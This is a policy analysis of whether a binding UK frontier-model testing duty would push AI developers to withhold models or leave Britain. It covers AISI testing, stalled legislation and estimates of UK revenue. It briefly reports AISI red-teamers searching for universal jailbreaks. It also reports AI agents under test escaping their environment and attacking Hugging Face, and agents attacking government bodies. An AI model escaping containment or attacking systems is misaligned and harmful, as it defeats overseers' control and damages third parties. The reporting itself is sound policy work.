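# Would binding frontier testing duties push AI developers away from Britain?

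## The testing duty Britain has considered

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Frontier models can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little human direction. Only a few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The British government examines these models through the AI Security Institute (AISI), which it founded in 2023. AISI has no regulatory powers, so it can test a model before launch only if the developer agrees to give it access.

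A testing duty would turn that agreement into a legal obligation for developers to submit frontier models for testing before or after releasing them in the UK. No British law imposes such a duty. Labour promised binding rules in 2024, ministers put them off, and a committee of MPs took the idea up again in November 2026. The recurring objection is that developers would withhold or delay models in Britain, or move people and investment out of the country. The strength of this objection depends partly on what the duty would require, and the proposals so far differ a good deal on that.

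### How AISI tests a model

AISI's work on a new model starts with pre-release access, which a developer gives an outside tester before the public launch. AISI then gives the model problems of graded difficulty and records how many it solves. In cyber security, the problems range from apprentice level to tasks that require up to ten years' experience, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 press release from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which then housed AISI. In biology and chemistry, AISI compares models with PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and checks whether a model helps non-experts do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do.

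Other tests concern safeguards, the protections meant to stop a model from helping with, say, an attack on a computer network. AISI's red-teamers act as hostile users and search for a "universal jailbreak", a general way round the model's safety rules. DSIT reported that the time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, though every system AISI had tested still had some weakness of this kind. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in the same release that the government works with developers to find and fix such faults before a system is widely used. A company that cooperates therefore gets expert testing of its product.

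The date of a test matters because the models change quickly. AISI at first estimated that the length of cyber tasks a model could complete on its own was doubling every eight months. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that AISI had cut that estimate to under five months by February 2026, and that it found still faster improvement in the strongest models released since. AISI can learn little about this year's model from a test of last year's, so it needs repeated access.

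It has no legal right to that access. The arrangement dates from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where developers voluntarily agreed to testing before deployment. Computer Weekly later described reports by Politico that AISI had been unable to access some developers' models. In May 2024 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused and to publish its reasons. Nobody could do much more than name them, because no statute backed the developers' promise.

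Ministers have presented the reliance on goodwill as a strength. In February 2025 the then technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) and described its work as rooted in partnerships with frontier companies (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). The partnerships have produced a large amount of testing. The institute now has more than 100 technical specialists, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement to Parliament. Its annual budget is about eight times the roughly $10 million its American counterpart receives, based on figures in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report. In October 2026 AISI again had access to major US models before their release, after an interruption earlier that autumn,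 according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. The arrangement is still voluntary, so any developer can refuse access to future models.

### The AI bill that ministers postponed

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). Observers expected a bill soon after the party took office. According to Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*, the bill would have required companies to provide their models to AISI for testing.

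The same article, from February 2025, reported that the government had delayed the bill until at least the summer. Ministers wanted to avoid a quarrel with the new American administration, and some feared that the law would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Accounts differ on how far the drafting had gone. A senior Labour source told The Guardian that there were "no hard proposals in terms of what the legislation looks like", while another source suggested that officials had a bill ready before Christmas.

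Parliament never received a legislative text for the duty. That left open which models it would cover, whether AISI had to see them before launch or could wait until afterwards, how long AISI could take, and what penalty a developer would face for refusing. These details would determine the burden on developers, so nobody outside government could measure that burden while ministers weighed the duty against the risk that developers would leave.

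The summer of 2025 passed without a bill. That December the LabourList article, whose author wants to prohibit the development of superintelligence, complained that more than a year had gone by since the promise. The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's planned laws for the new parliamentary session, contained no AI bill either. A few weeks later, in a House of Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026), a peer called for AI principles to be put into law and quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, which considers the government's approach "increasingly out of step with public attitudes". Work on the bill had lapsed by the time Andy Burnham became prime minister in July, and his government later abolished DSIT.

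### The AI clause in the cyber security bill

A separate bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, was already before Parliament. It would update the 2018 regulations on the security of network and information systems. Those regulations bind operators of essential services in energy, health, transport, drinking water and digital infrastructure, along with some digital service providers, according to a speech in Parliament recorded by Westminster Brief. The bill would extend them to data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT, and would require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It deals mainly with organisations that run services, and concerns frontier model developers chiefly as suppliers to other organisations.

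In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, choosing each step itself.) Pressure to include AI in the bill grew after that. Mondaq's *Cyber And AI Regulation In The UK* reports that Lord Tarassenko sought three amendments on statutory powers for AISI. These came closer to a testing duty than anything the government had offered since 2024. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported on 4 September that ministers were separately exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious risks to national security.

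On 12 October Narayan told Parliament that the government could not rely solely on the companies to assess the risks of their own technology, and that it would consider how the bill might better protect essential services. In a speech he also advised developers not to release a system whose risks they could not control, but there was no sanction for doing so. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute criticised the package, telling ITPro that it held "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

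A week later the government tabled an amendment. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it is meant to help the government understand how cyber incidents involving AI happen and prevent them from recurring. Secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under an act, would follow, with an industry consultation.

Press accounts of the clause conflict. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and require developers to test their models, with sanctions for those that do not comply. She writes that if an energy company or a data centre uses a model, the model and its developer could both fall within the bill as a critical supplier. Miller, in *Cyber security*, an opinion article for the broadcaster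 LBC, describes a much narrower power for the government to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Reporting a near miss would remain voluntary.

Both writers are arguing a case. Smith objects to how quickly ministers introduced the clause and to its reach. Miller, chief technology officer of an AI security company, thinks it is too weak. Miller's account has somewhat better support, because he quotes the condition that triggers the power, and that condition fits the government's stated purpose of learning from incidents. The two accounts may also overlap, since a power to investigate an incident could well extend to inspecting a company or ordering a test, and future regulations would settle much of its reach. The government front bench was also uncertain about the clause. Miller reports that when the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked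 for an example of an incident it would capture, the minister said he might have to write to her.

Under either reading, the clause does not create a standing duty to submit every frontier model to AISI before release. Smith's reading comes closest because ministers could order tests, but they would be using a discretionary power over suppliers to essential services.

The bill has passed most of its stages in Parliament. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) lists its introduction in the Commons on 12 November 2025, its third reading there on 16 June 2026 and its committee sittings in the Lords on 1 and 3 September. The Lords added the AI amendment late, at what Smith called the last substantive stage for amendments, and MPs have since debated the bill with the clause in it. The bill had still not become law when the prime minister spoke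 about AI on 30 November. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, published after he spoke, lists it among the things the government "plans to pass".

### What the Commons committee recommended

On 18 November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, published *Guardrails for Growth*. It called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and listed ten critical weaknesses in British safeguards, including the lack of statutory powers to access models. Ministers had tabled their clause a month earlier, so this finding is a further reason to doubt that the clause provides such a power.

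SCL, a British society for technology law, summarises the evidence behind the finding. Developers told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but they apply different safety thresholds and each decides whether its own system has met them. Independent evaluators have no guaranteed access to the models to check those decisions. AISI has the expertise, but without a legal framework its work depends on the companies' cooperation and on its ability to recruit. The committee also heard that nobody can reliably recall some models once users have copied and distributed them widely, so testing those models after release would be too late to prevent harm.

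Under the committee's scheme, developers of designated high-risk systems would have to support their safety claims with evidence and give independent evaluators meaningful access. A material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a fresh assessment. A company that updates its models every few months could therefore face a continuing duty to test, whereas the 2024 bill might have required only a single handover. It is less clear which companies the scheme would cover, because a list of designated systems would need defined harms and risk thresholds, and the committee itself counts their absence among the ten weaknesses.

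Enforcement would go to a new regulator, separate from AISI. On SCL's summary, it could:

- make a developer have outsiders check what it claims about safety
- halt training or tests that carry a high risk
- postpone a launch or forbid it
- suspend a service whose risks nobody can control

Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, and AISI would give them technical evidence. Under this split, AISI would remain a scientific body that companies could deal with much as they do now, and someone else would have the power to punish companies.

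These powers go far beyond the 2024 plan as the press described it. The committee's regulator could delay or block a launch, whereas a company that only has to hand over a model for testing may still be free to launch on its chosen date. The objection that developers would leave Britain is therefore stronger against the committee's scheme, and an estimate of how they would react to one scheme cannot be assumed to apply to the other.

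The committee regards safeguards as good for the economy. It calculates from OECD productivity estimates that AI could make Britain's economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and argues that effective protections would give businesses the confidence to adopt the technology. It also sees AI assurance, the business of checking AI systems for others, as a potential export industry. This reasoning is mostly about firms that buy or check AI. Growth in adoption would also depend to some extent on whether the firms that make frontier models would accept the rules and stay, which is a separate question.

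### The prime minister's statement of 30 November

Twelve days after the committee reported, Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons select committees. He read aloud parts of a letter that AISI's directors had written to him over the weekend (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They believe, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. They also wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports, and that no reliable evidence shows these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

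Burnham proposed four guardrails. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks; and the technology should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The third resembles a testing duty, but he proposed it as a term of an international agreement, a "Manchester Compact" that he hopes the G20 group of large economies will adopt at its leaders' summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. He conceded that the world could not wait until then to act. AISI is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and he will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

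The statement did not change the law for companies already selling models in Britain. Burnham asked them to be transparent and responsible and offered AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Some in the industry thought this was too gentle. Stuart Harvey, who runs a data company, told ITPro that the UK should consider making transparency "a condition of operating here". The government's next announcement, due the following week, was to be a National Cyber Action Plan.

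In early December 2026 the powers that bear on a developer of frontier models stood as follows.

| Measure | What it asks of the developer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AISI testing | Access to a model, if the developer agrees | Operating, with no legal force |
| Network security regulations of 2018 | Nothing specific to frontier models | In force |
| AI bill planned in 2024 | Handing models to AISI for testing | Never introduced |
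| AI clause in the cyber security bill | Information after an incident, on Miller's reading; inspection and tests as well, on Smith's | Before Parliament, not yet law |
| AI Safety and Security Bill | Access for evaluators, proof of safety claims, obedience to orders to pause or delay | Committee recommendation |
| Burnham's guardrails | Openness about risks and checks by independent experts | Aim for a G20 agreement in November 2027 |

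## What leaving Britain would mean, and who says it would happen

The flight-risk objection is the claim that Britain would lose models, staff or investment if it imposed a testing duty. The strongest version combines points made by different people. Britain relies on frontier models owned by foreign companies, and British businesses need the newest ones to compete and to defend their networks against attackers who already have them. But Britain is only one of many markets for the developers, so even a modest cost or a short delay could persuade them to launch elsewhere first. They could also put their next office or data centre in a country with lighter requirements. Britain might then have fewer models to test and fewer jobs.

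### Who makes the objection

Ministers postponed the AI bill in February 2025 because they worried that regulation could make Britain less attractive to AI companies, according to one of the three Labour sources behind The Guardian's *UK delays plans to regulate AI* (2025). City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* said the worry was about investment, particularly from American firms. Peter Mandelson, then ambassador to Washington, had reportedly drafted proposals to make Britain the main hub for American AI investment.

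This is second-hand evidence of what ministers feared, and the Guardian quoted no company that threatened to leave. Ministers who wanted to please Washington also had a reason to shelve the bill, whether or not any developer would have left. The American vice-president, JD Vance, had just attacked European AI regulation at a summit in Paris, where Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration that 66 other countries endorsed. Jackson (2025) reports in *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* that Onwurah, who chaired the Commons technology committee at the time, said her committee had asked whether the bill's absence was a response to such criticism.

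Jackson wrote that stricter rules could deter Google and Meta from expanding in the UK, but she cited no statement from either company. She also cited a Microsoft report that found taking five more years to roll out AI could cost Britain over £150 billion. That figure is for slow adoption across the whole economy, so it is little help in estimating the cost of a launch that comes a few weeks late.

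In her October 2026 UnHerd article, Smith was more concerned with access than with investment. She argued that Britain depends on American and Chinese general-purpose models because no British developer makes them. Her example was a flaw that had come to light that week in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. Whoever found it had used OpenAI's tools. She said that regulatory friction was already slowing British access, and cited research finding that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK, compared with 11% in the EU. The percentages alone do not show why developers did so.

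Some companies in the industry warn about badly designed rules. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, a London company that makes AI video software, said that rules aimed at hypothetical catastrophes could end up covering routine uses. In an interview for *British AI firm Synthesia warns 'sci-fi' fears risk choking UK tech* (Koopman, 2026), he said that a British company that built a model into its customer service might face extra approvals and questions of liability. Carla Baker of Palo Alto Networks, an American cyber security company, told Infosecurity Magazine that heavy-handed regulation would stifle British competitiveness. Voica's complaint is mainly about the burden on companies that use AI, most of which can't easily leave. Neither he nor Baker said that a frontier developer would leave Britain.

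None of these people speaks for a frontier developer. OpenAI has publicly backed mandatory safety rules, according to TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK*, though a company can favour rules in general and still dislike a particular British one.

### Who expects safeguards to help

The Commons committee that published *Guardrails for Growth* expects safeguards to reassure small businesses in particular, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The December 2025 LabourList article similarly argued that Britain can't safely use AI for growth unless it regulates the most advanced systems. These arguments are compatible with the objection that developers would leave, because a testing duty could make small businesses more willing to buy AI while making American developers less willing to sell it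 in Britain.

Steven Farmer, a partner at the law firm Pillsbury, disputed the objection that binding duties would drive away investment. He told City AM in February 2025 that businesses want certainty, that the EU had given it to them, and that the kind of uncertainty Britain risked "can drag on innovation and investment". He gave no figures, but his point has gained some force since then, because ministers have neither passed the bill nor ruled one out, and companies choosing where to put a laboratory have had to guess at the rules.

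Other critics object to letting the companies' preferences decide the matter. In a Lords debate in November 2024, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), a peer agreed that Britain should want investment from large technology firms but asked the government to deter their bad behaviour rather than defer to them. The peer also feared that the biggest firms could hold back the smaller ones that will produce future growth. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) criticised the foreign policy behind the 2025 delay and concluded that a strategy based only on closeness to the US "looks less sensible with every passing day".

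Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has tried to meet the industry's complaint about design. In September 2026 it called for an AI bill with heavier obligations for riskier systems and lighter ones for the rest, and said the law should not place unjustified burdens on business (Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*). Such a bill could spare most of the companies Voica was worried about from the heavier obligations, but it would not settle how the handful of frontier developers would respond.

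### Four kinds of departure

"Leaving Britain" can mean four different things, and they hurt different people.

Non-release means that a developer sells a model elsewhere but never offers it in the UK. The main losers are British customers, including start-ups that build products on other companies' models and security teams that use them to find flaws. Britain would still be exposed to the model's dangers, since an attacker or AI agent abroad can reach British computers whether or not the model is on sale in Britain. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, mentions reports of cyberattacks on government bodies in Australia, the US and Canada by agents from American laboratories. Foreign models could also be switched off after Britain has come to rely on them. Two researchers at the University of Surrey call this the "foreign kill switch" and recommend that Britain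 run frontier AI on local equipment to guard against it.

In a staggered launch, a developer releases a model in other countries first and in the UK later. The same customers lose out, but only until the UK release. The harm depends on how long they wait and how fast the models are improving. AISI's estimate for cyber tasks implies that the length of task the best models can handle would at least double in five months, so even a five-month delay could matter a good deal to someone defending a network.

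Relocation means moving existing staff, offices or legal headquarters out of the UK. British customers might not notice, because they could still buy the same model from abroad. The losses would fall on employees who can't or won't move, on the universities and start-ups that exchange people with the laboratory, and on the Treasury. AISI might gain a few recruits at first from those who stayed, but over time it would have fewer specialists to hire.

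Diverted investment is new hiring, offices or data centres that would have come to the UK but go elsewhere. It harms the people who would have had the jobs, most of whom never find out. This kind of departure best fits the fear City AM described in 2025.

| Departure | How reversible it is | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-release | Quickly reversible, if the developer chooses to start selling | A model on sale elsewhere but still missing from the UK many months later |
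| Staggered launch | Ends when the model arrives, but customers don't get the lost time back | Launch dates in the UK compared with those in similar countries |
| Relocation | Slow and expensive to reverse once a team has scattered | Office closures, a fall in UK staff, a change of registered headquarters |
| Diverted investment | Hiring can resume, but a data centre built abroad will stay there | Shortlists of sites, company documents, or UK growth that falls behind growth elsewhere |

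It is easier to find evidence that a developer left Britain than evidence of why it left. A model might reach Britain late because of data-protection law or a shortage of computing capacity, or because the developer chose a trusted-access release, offering it only to selected organisations. American policy can also keep models from Britain. AISI lost access in autumn 2026 because the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the US, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Britain had no testing duty at the time, so the loss can't have been a reaction to one. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that it was still unclear in mid-October whether Washington's new framework for frontier models would stop developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

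### Duties triggered by supply and by location

The kind of departure a duty encourages depends on what brings a company under it. Parliament could apply the duty to anyone who offers a frontier model to users in the UK, or to anyone who develops one there.

A developer can't escape a supply-triggered duty by moving its laboratory abroad, because it has to submit its model for testing as long as it offers the model to British users. It can lawfully avoid the test only by not offering the model in Britain or by delaying its launch there, so the duty gives it a reason to withhold or stagger releases but very little reason to relocate. Under a location trigger, a developer can avoid the test by building its model in another country and still sell to British customers. This encourages developers to relocate and divert investment, but gives them no reason to withhold a model.

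In a recent copyright case, Getty Images alleged, among other things, that Stability AI had copied its pictures to train an image generator. That claim depended on location. Breese reports that by the time of the trial, Getty accepted there was no evidence the training had taken place in the UK and dropped the claim. Developers could make the same defence against a testing duty that covered only models trained in Britain.

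A duty limited to frontier models trained in Britain might also cover very little. Narayan told an audience at Labour's 2026 conference that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the country. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, replied that the copyright claim overstated the law, since developers may train on their own or licensed material, and those who infringe copyright usually risk a civil lawsuit. If Narayan is roughly right about the practical obstacles, few frontier models will be trained in Britain anyway, and the duty would drive hardly anyone away.

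Duties triggered by supply are difficult to enforce against foreign companies. In March 2026 the Lords voted by 203 to 148 to make it an offence to supply a chatbot that promotes terrorism or that nobody has assessed for that risk. The Home Office minister Lord Hanson objected that the offences would apply only to companies based in the UK (de Wolfe, in *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots that promote terrorism*). To avoid the gap he described, a testing duty would have to cover foreign developers expressly. Ministers would also need a way to penalise a company with no British staff or property, most obviously by barring its model from sale.

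The British proposals differ on this point, and some are vague. Labour's manifesto promise did not say where a company had to develop its models to be covered. The Guardian gave ChatGPT, an American product, as an example of what the 2024 bill would have covered, so ministers probably meant it to apply to models supplied in Britain. Two proposals backed by the campaign group ControlAI depend more on where AI is developed or run. The group's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* aims to prevent the development of superintelligence "within the United Kingdom". A "kill switch" amendment that the group supported would have let ministers shut down AI in British data centres, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*.

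If Smith is right, the AI clause in the cyber security bill would apply to a model because it is used in Britain. It could apply even to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, so a developer might be covered without having sold anything in Britain, and refusing British customers would not reliably exempt it.

The Commons committee's scheme has features of both triggers, because its safeguards would apply during development as well as at deployment. The proposed regulator could enforce a pause in training directly against a laboratory in London, but it could probably do little against a company that trains its models in California beyond threatening to close the British market to it. The scheme would therefore give a London laboratory a reason to move that a duty triggered only by supply would not.

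### How the triggers would affect three companies

A supply-triggered duty applies in full to an American developer with British customers and no British staff. The developer has nobody to relocate, so it can comply, launch late or give up its British sales, and it will compare the cost of the test with the value of those sales. A location-triggered duty affects it only if it thinks of opening a laboratory in Britain, and is then a reason not to.

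A London laboratory whose parent company sells worldwide is in a different position. Google DeepMind is the best-known example. If the duty depends on supply, the parent gains no exemption by moving the researchers to California, because it will still want to sell the model in Britain. It might cut its British staff out of annoyance, to put pressure on ministers, or because a company with no assets in the country is harder to fine, but those are weaker motives than escaping the duty altogether. If the duty depends on location, the parent's choices depend on how the law defines development. If the definition covers only the place where the training computers are, the parent could run the training in a foreign data centre and leave its researchers in London. It would have to move people only if the definition covered the design work too.

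A company that left Britain to avoid mandatory testing might not escape it for long by moving to the United States. The American AI Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced on 10 November 2026, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to their most powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days to evaluate a model and could take 30 more (MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). The bill has not become law, and current American policy relies on a voluntary framework.

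The last case is a British start-up with few British customers. It can easily avoid a supply-triggered duty without moving, since it would lose little revenue by ending sales in Britain. A location-triggered duty would apply to every model it builds, including those it sells only abroad. TechRadar points out that a company with billions of dollars can pay for expensive independent testing much more easily. The start-up therefore has the strongest reason of the three to relocate, or its founders may start it in another country, which is diverted investment. A threshold that limited the duty to the most capable models, as OpenAI's call to concentrate on the biggest companies suggests, could prevent much of this. Few start-ups would come under the duty, although an ambitious one might still expect to reach the threshold later.

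### The argument in four premises

The objection can now be set out as an argument:

1. A testing duty would be costly for developers, beyond what they already do voluntarily or under other countries' laws.
2. The UK market is too small to justify that added cost.
3. Past launches show that developers withhold or delay models because of regulation.
4. Nothing else, such as staff, research sites or government partnerships, holds developers in Britain.

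Therefore, a testing duty would make developers withhold or delay models in Britain, or move people and investment out of it.

The premises about cost and market size depend on each other. A developer will accept an added cost close to zero to stay in a small market, and a heavy cost to stay in a valuable enough one. A country has market leverage when firms would lose more by leaving than by complying. Past launches are evidence of how companies have weighed this, but only for decisions to withhold a product or to launch it later in some countries than in others.

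The premise that nothing else holds developers in Britain matters mostly if leaving means relocating or investing elsewhere. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, gave the premise some support when it told PoliticsHome that talent, universities and start-ups are not enough to guarantee Britain's competitiveness, and that the country must also build technologies that others depend on. But competitiveness involves more than keeping existing laboratories, and talent could be enough to keep them.

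Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion is too broad for a duty that applies whenever a developer supplies a model in Britain. The premises would support a prediction that some models would arrive late or not at all. They would not show that developers would move their laboratories, because developers that moved would still have to test the models they supplied in Britain. The following sections examine each premise in turn, starting with the value of the UK market, which limits how much a developer would pay to stay in it.

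## What the UK market is worth to a developer

No frontier developer appears to publish its revenue from British customers, so the claim that the UK market is too small to justify the cost of a testing duty must rest on estimates. Britain has about 3% of the leading chatbots' users and probably accounts for between 1.5% and 6% of their developers' revenue. At current sales, that share would be worth roughly $0.6 billion to $2.3 billion a year to OpenAI and $1 billion to $4 billion to Anthropic.

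### Britain's share of use

In February 2025, OpenAI placed the UK among its top three countries for developers building on its technology and for paid ChatGPT subscriptions, UKTN (2025) reported. The ranking doesn't show the UK's share, and a country in third place could hold 10% of subscriptions or 4%. It is also nearly two years old. ChatGPT had just over 300 million weekly users then and more than a billion by August 2026, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the investment research firm Sacra. India alone had 100 million weekly users by February 2026, TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI’s Second-Largest Market* (2026) reports. Students drove much of that growth, and they probably spend less than companies do, so Britain may still rank higher for payments than for users.

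Outside estimates put Britain's share of ChatGPT's visitors at about 3%. Elfsight, a software vendor citing the traffic-measurement firm Similarweb, gives 3.34% for the UK and 19.9% for the US. PA Life published an estimate of 2.7% for April 2026, which made Britain the eighth-largest market. Neither source is strong. Elfsight says the American share declined from 17% to 19.9%, though that is a rise, and PA Life mistakenly treats all of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users as paying customers. Web traffic also doesn't count people who use the app or companies that build ChatGPT's models into their own software.

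Better evidence comes from Deutsche Bank, whose analysts studied payments in the UK, Germany, France, Italy and Spain. Fortune (2025) reported in October that those five countries had 15% of ChatGPT's users. Britain has about a fifth of their combined population, so its share would be about 3% if people in all five used ChatGPT at the same rate. If that rate held across the EU, the EU would have around a fifth of the world's users, roughly as many as the United States.

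Anthropic publishes more about where people use its chatbot, Claude. *Where people use Claude AI the most* (Wanyoike, 2026) reports that the UK had 3.2% of global use in Anthropic's 2025 data. The US had 21.6%, and Germany, France and Canada had between 2.1% and 2.6% each. *India Ranks Among Top Claude Users But Anthropic Flags Widening AI Divide* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) places Britain among the top five countries in a later sample, from November 2025. Anthropic's brief on India puts that country second in the sample, with 5.8%, so Britain's share must have been lower.

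Britain's share of Claude use is small mostly because its population is small. Anthropic's *Geography* describes an index that divides each country's share of use by its share of the working-age population. The UK scores 2.67 and the US 3.62, according to Windows Central's *A new Anthropic report shows where AI is spreading fastest*, so Claude use per working-age person in the UK is about three-quarters of the US level.

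These figures cover conversations on Claude's own website and apps. But according to Sacra, 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage, largely businesses running Claude inside their own systems. A London bank that spends millions of pounds this way may hardly appear in the chat data.

### Accounts, surveys and public contracts

Turnover at OpenAI's British subsidiary rose from £79.2 million in 2024 to £293 million in 2025, according to *Brutális összegeket fizet az OpenAI Londonban* (2026) in the Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság. The 2025 figure is about $390 million, or 3% of the $13.07 billion worldwide revenue given in TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). That percentage matches Britain's share of users only by coincidence, and the subsidiary's turnover is not the missing figure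 for OpenAI's revenue from the UK market.

The subsidiary does research and other work for its American parent, which repays its costs and adds a margin. Its turnover therefore depends on what OpenAI spends in London, not directly on what British customers pay. Staff costs alone came to £258 million, including £167.8 million in share awards, as Ingham reports in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (2026). Bigger awards would have raised turnover even if OpenAI had gained no British subscribers.

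City AM's *OpenAI* mistakenly treated the previous year's accounts as evidence that the company had "raked in millions of pounds" since launching ChatGPT in the UK. The subsidiary had current assets of £56.2 million, but it owed £39.8 million to other parts of the group.

Official surveys measure how many firms use AI, but not how much they spend on it. The Office for National Statistics found that 23% of British businesses used some form of AI in late September 2025, up from 9% two years earlier. Eurostat's figure for the EU in 2025 was 20%, though its survey asks a different question and excludes firms with fewer than ten staff. A company counts as a user whether it has bought one subscription or rebuilt its software around Claude, and the AI it uses may not be a frontier model.

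Known public contracts are small by comparison. An agreement in October 2025 gave 2,500 staff at the Ministry of Justice access to ChatGPT. Even at £50 a month per person, it would bring in only £1.5 million a year. Contract registers also miss some of what departments buy, because developers sell a lot through other companies. Amazon and Google handled 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025, according to a Reuters report on a confidential copy of the company's stock market filing, published in Business Standard as *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

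### From use to revenue

That filing is the best basis for an estimate. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion, nearly two-thirds of it from the United States. Americans accounted for only 21.6% of Claude use, so they must have paid far more per unit of use than people elsewhere. The rest of the world supplied the remaining revenue, say 35%.

Britain accounts for about 4% of use outside the US. If all those countries paid at the same rate, Britain would supply 4% of that 35%, or 1.4% of the total. This estimate is probably too low, because British companies can afford more than most customers in India or Brazil.

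Suppose all the non-American revenue comes from the seven richest countries among the ten heaviest users: Japan, South Korea, the UK, Germany, France, Canada and Australia. Britain has about 16% of their combined use, which would give it 5.7% of Anthropic's revenue. This is probably too high, because customers in Singapore, Israel, the Netherlands and many other places also pay. If British users paid as much as Americans for each unit of use, the share would be nearly 10%, but Britain would then supply more than a quarter of non-American revenue.

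The table applies these shares to current sales. OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Kitson summarises in *OpenAI sees quarterly revenue rise by nearly 50% to $10bn* (2026). Sacra puts Anthropic's revenue for the same quarter at just under $17 billion. Multiplying these figures by four gives yearly rates.

| Assumption | UK share of revenue | OpenAI, at $40bn a year | Anthropic, at $68bn a year |
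|---|---|---|---|
| All countries outside the US pay at the same rate | 1.4% | $0.6bn | $1.0bn |
| UK share of revenue equals UK share of use | 3.2% | $1.3bn | $2.2bn |
| Seven rich countries supply all non-US revenue | 5.7% | $2.3bn | $3.9bn |

The estimates for OpenAI are less reliable because they assume its sales follow the same pattern as Anthropic's. OpenAI has many more individual subscribers, and its claim that Britain ranks in the top three for paid subscriptions suggests that Britain's share is above the bottom of the range. The American share of Anthropic's revenue may also have changed in 2026, when the company earned seven times as much in nine months as in the whole of 2025.

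### What this year's revenue leaves out

A developer that left Britain would lose the profit on its British sales, which is smaller than the revenue. If it were short of computing power, it might recover some of that profit by giving the capacity its British customers had used to customers in other countries. Anthropic has been short enough to spend $5 billion on expensive short-term capacity, which Sacra gives as the main reason its margin fell in the third quarter. Leaving would become less attractive as more capacity arrived. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future purchases and leases, and it will need paying customers in as many countries as possible to cover them.

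A developer has more reason to stay in Britain if it looks a few years ahead. Customers that Anthropic had a year earlier now spend about nine times as much with it. Losing a British customer this year therefore also means losing what it would have spent later, possibly to a rival. Sacra notes that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new models come out. Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. A developer that stayed out of Britain for six months could find its customers relying on a competitor.

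This pressure depends on what rivals do. If a testing duty delayed every developer's new model by the same number of weeks, none would gain customers from the others. A developer that refused to comply while the rest complied would lose customers to them.

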